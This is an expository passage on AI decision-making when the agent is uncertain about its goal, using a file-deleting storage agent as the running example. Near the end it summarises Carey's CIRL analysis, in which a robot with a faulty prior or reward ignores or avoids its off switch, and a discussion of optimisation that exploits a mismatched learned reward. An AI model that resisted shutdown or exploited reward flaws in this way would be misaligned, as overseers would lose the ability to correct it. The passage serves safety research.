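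*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the same point about an agent that averages over ethical theories. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets a million times too much influence. For an averaging agent, multiplying a goal's scores by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the odds on that goal by that factor. At p = 0.5, a factor of 1.4 is enough to make Leave as good as Delete. A designer who does not know the conversion rate therefore gains little from a precise p.

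Because of this equivalence, doubt about the units can be handled under maximality and E-admissibility by widening the range of p. Suppose p runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the right factor for the second goal is anywhere from 1/2 to 2. Both tests then give the same results as the original table with p running from about 0.18 to 0.82. This method doesn't work for the worst-case rule, which compares one action's value under one weighting with another action's value under a different weighting, so changing the scale affects more than the odds.

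Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed several ways to put different theories on one scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares methods that make some statistic of the scores equal for every theory:

- *Range normalisation*, which Ted Lockhart proposed, makes the gap between the best and worst options the same. It assumes that every theory has equally much at stake between its extremes, and it ignores the options in between.
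- *Variance normalisation* makes the average squared distance from the mean the same. It assumes that the theories have equal stakes across all the options, so every option affects the scale.

The paper tentatively favours variance normalisation, because it follows from natural assumptions under each of two precise definitions of giving every theory an equal say. Other proposals equalise the gap between the mean and the maximum, or between the mean and the minimum.

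The next table shows the effect on the files, using p = 0.5 for averaging and p from 0.3 to 0.7 for the worst-case rule. The regrets are calculated over goals.

| Scale | Averaging | Worst-case rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Delete | Leave | Archive |
| Second goal tripled | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Each goal runs from 0 to 1 | Delete and Leave tie | Archive | Archive |
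| Equal variance, mean of 0 | Delete, narrowly | Archive | Archive |

When scores under each goal run from 0 to 1, Archive scores 0.43 and 0.4 under the two goals, while Delete and Leave each score 1 under one and 0 under the other. The lower expectation is 0.41 for Archive and 0.3 for each of the other two. The worst-case rule depends on each goal's zero point, so the designer is making one more choice by setting each goal's mean to 0, as in the last row.

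#### Scales that depend on the options

The same paper distinguishes *narrow* methods, which set a new scale for every decision, from *broad* ones, which set one scale across all the decisions the agent might face. Narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A.

Rescaling each goal to run from 0 to 1 also lets an option that nobody would choose affect the result. Suppose p = 0.45, so the agent leaves the files. It then becomes able to wipe the whole drive, which scores 10 under "free up space" and −20 under "remove what nobody uses". Wiping is never better than deleting, but it widens the second goal's range, which now runs from −20 to 5. After rescaling, the difference between Delete and Leave under that goal shrinks from 1 to 0.2, so the agent deletes the files.

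Variance normalisation has a similar weakness if the agent lists the same action twice. With the original three actions, the averaging agent at p = 0.5 narrowly prefers Delete. If it lists two equivalent ways of deleting the files, the variances change and it prefers Leave. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares such methods partly by whether they are indifferent to clones.

No method avoids every problem of this kind. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that if a normalisation never leads to an option that is worse by every theory, and lets no single theory dictate the result, it can be neither independent of irrelevant alternatives nor immune to lying. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalisation and other approaches that avoid comparing theories directly can prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every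 theory the person finds at all credible.

A narrow scale, which rescales the goals separately for each job, can leave every goal worse off. For example, an agent might give three goals equal weight and face three yes-or-no jobs. In each job, two goals gain 1 from "yes" and the third loses 3, and a different goal loses each time. Because each job has only two options, rescaling makes every goal's stake in it equal. The agent therefore says yes to each job, since "yes" is better for two of the three goals. Over the three jobs, each goal gains 1 twice and loses 3 once, so it ends up 1 point worse off than if the agent had said no throughout. A fixed scale prevents this, because the agent then maximises a single average goal.

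Designers of the storage agent have an advantage over moral philosophers because both goals are guesses about what the same company wants. The designers can therefore ask what the company would pay to avoid each mistake. If losing files in use would do three times as much damage as this table assumes, they should triple the second column. A normalisation that undid this change would remove information.

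### One far-fetched goal with extreme scores

A goal with a tiny weight can determine the choice if its scores are large enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One room contains a collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the other contains four people. The robot gives 99% of its weight to a utilitarian theory and 1% to a theory of strict duties.

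| Choice | Utilitarian score | Duty score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory it considers 99 times more plausible. It would also go right under Wald's worst-case rule, however small the weight on the theory of duties.

For the files, suppose the designers add a third goal, "never alter any file", which scores −10,000 for Delete and Archive and 0 for Leave. If the remaining weight is split equally between the original goals, an averaging agent stops deleting once the third goal's weight exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If the original goals' relative weights can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case rule stops deleting once the third goal's weight exceeds about 1 in 50,000. The regret rule, applied to goals, switches to Leave as soon as the third goal is added.

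An equally far-fetched goal, under which a full disk causes a disaster, would make the averaging agent delete the files instead of leaving them, which may look like the harmless result. If the list includes both goals, the agent's choice depends on which has the larger weight. A difference of about 1 in 10,000 can be enough to decide it, and nobody has evidence precise enough to establish a difference that small.

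#### Bounded scores

Designers can limit how low any result can score. With a limit of −100, a third goal with a weight of 0.001 lowers Delete's score by only 0.1 points, and the averaging agent deletes the files again. But the agent then treats a loss of 10,000 as no worse than a loss of 100, so it would give up nothing to reduce the larger loss to the smaller one. Szabo and colleagues doubt that designers can simply normalise away such differences, because under some theories the stakes really are enormous.

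A cap also barely helps the worst-case rule if the credal set comes from ε-contamination by any weighting. At ε = 0.2, the far-fetched goal can have a weight of 0.2 even if its weight in the best guess is almost zero. Delete's lower expectation is then about 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16, so the agent leaves the files. Berger and Berliner in some cases allowed only contaminations with a single peak, but an unordered list of goals has no order in which to define a peak. Designers would instead need to put an upper bound on the far-fetched goal's weight.

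#### A plausibility cut-off

An agent could ignore every goal whose weight is below, for example, 1%. Its choice then depends on how finely the designers divide the list of goals. Deletion might be a disaster under each of ten goals with weights of 0.5%. The agent would ignore all ten, even though there is a 5% chance that one of them is the intended goal.

A cut-off can also remove protection that designers want. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee against unprecedented events relies on a pessimistic world-model with a small prior weight (1% in the earlier example). An agent that discarded every model with a weight below 2% would lose that guarantee.

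Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives to plain averaging. One discards part of the weight at the extremes before averaging, and the other compares actions by their median score. They prove that plain averaging is fanatical to the greatest possible degree, that trimming is less so, and that the median is not fanatical at all. Under either the median or a sufficiently trimmed mean, the robot goes to the left-hand room.

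The median has the opposite fault. With two goals, it depends only on whichever has more than half the weight. At p = 0.51, the storage agent would delete the files even if Delete scored −1,000 under the other goal.

#### Weights on the weightings

Another remedy keeps extreme weightings in the set but gives them less influence. This works only if the scores are bounded or a weighting's influence shrinks as fast as its scores grow. If an agent multiplies each weighting's regret by that weighting's plausibility, a regret of 1,000 under a weighting with a plausibility of 0.01 still counts as 10, more than any regret in the original example.

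Smooth ambiguity aversion can make capture worse. Suppose an agent assigns 99% second-order probability to a weighting under which Delete is worth 5, and 1% to one under which it is worth −20. Simple averaging gives 4.75. The smooth rule with θ = 1 gives about −15.4, because its exponential function magnifies the bad case. A designer who chooses this rule to make the credal set's boundary less sharp needs to limit the scores first.

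### When the intended goal is missing

The list of goals can also be too short. Suppose the designers consider only "free up space" and "cut the storage bill", and both give the scores in the first column. Delete then has the highest guarantee and no regret, and it is the only action that maximality permits. In a robust Bayesian analysis, the choice would be the same under every weighting. If the company wanted only unused files removed, every rule would still select Delete, which removes the wrong files, and the analysis would not reveal the mistake.

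Such an agent also has no reason to defer, because it would see any refusal as a mistake. A badly wrong prior has almost the same effect. If the agent lists the intended goal but gives it a weight of only 0.02, then by the earlier formula it should defer only to an engineer who errs less than about 1.4% of the time.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection to the off-switch game. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human fully knows. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. With probability 0.1, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

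The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are more than 1, so no order from the human could change its choice, even though it is still uncertain about θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which causes a loss of 50 and lowers the human's average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average cannot exceed 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6 whatever the human does.

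Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways of making the robot respect it:

| Design | Behaviour of the faulty robot | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the shutdown order | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, but the robot can avoid the switch | Avoids the switch | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the correct robot | 0 |
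| Reward equal to what it would otherwise expect, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| Same reward, but avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids the switch | Negative |

Carey notes that, with a trivial change to the example, an error in the prior would cause the same problems. The theorems that support deferring assume that the robot has the correct posterior, but here its beliefs never converge on the truth.

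Carey's objection also applies to the test for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model explains the orders. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. The human's orders all look to it like the same action, so it concludes that its model is perfect and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely, which means ignoring the off switch if the good action was shutting down.

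These examples use invented probabilities and losses, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Still, they make a strong case against relying on uncertainty about the goal as the only safeguard. Carey would prefer a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, which should have no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, proving that a small set of specified utilities is enough for an agent to accept correction in a version of the partially observable off-switch game. Designers would need to specify those utilities correctly, but they would not need a complete list of goals.

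### How much a nearby goal costs

Leaving out the intended goal does less damage if the agent has listed a similar one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies demonstrations that fit a reward near the intended one without fitting it exactly. The expert's shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from ordinary estimation error.

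One cause of mismatch is a wrong assumption about how consistently the expert chooses the better action. If the expert is in effect twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner infers a reward twice as large. The ranking of actions by average reward under that goal stays the same. But if the agent compares that goal with another, the error doubles the first goal's influence, just as a wrong conversion rate would.

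Other errors about human behaviour change more than the scale. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both a person's goal and how the person chooses. It also cites Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong assumption about how people choose almost always produces a wrong reward. Its own method learns the connection between behaviour and reward from data. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), even the earlier methods that model human errors assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. An engineer who is still working out what to do with old files would break that assumption.

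As Fluri's work on learned rewards showed, optimisation can turn a small mismatch into a large one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that people's past choices happened to reward, and α measures how well the reward matches acceptability. Suppose α = 0.7. An answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.63, while a worse answer with q = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.72. An agent that searches for high scores will find the worse answer. The paper gives an example in which training on the learned reward lowers the true rate of acceptable answers although the reward had looked predictive.

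Designers can test for some of these errors by varying the assumptions about feedback as well as the prior. *MAVRL* (2026) does this for a method that learns from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the agent. In some of its tests, the people giving feedback choose almost at random while the method assumes they are nearly rational. Other tests add noise to the ratings or change how readily people stop the agent. The researchers introduce these errors both separately and together. All of them are errors in the model of how the data arise, which Pericchi considers typically more important than errors in the prior.
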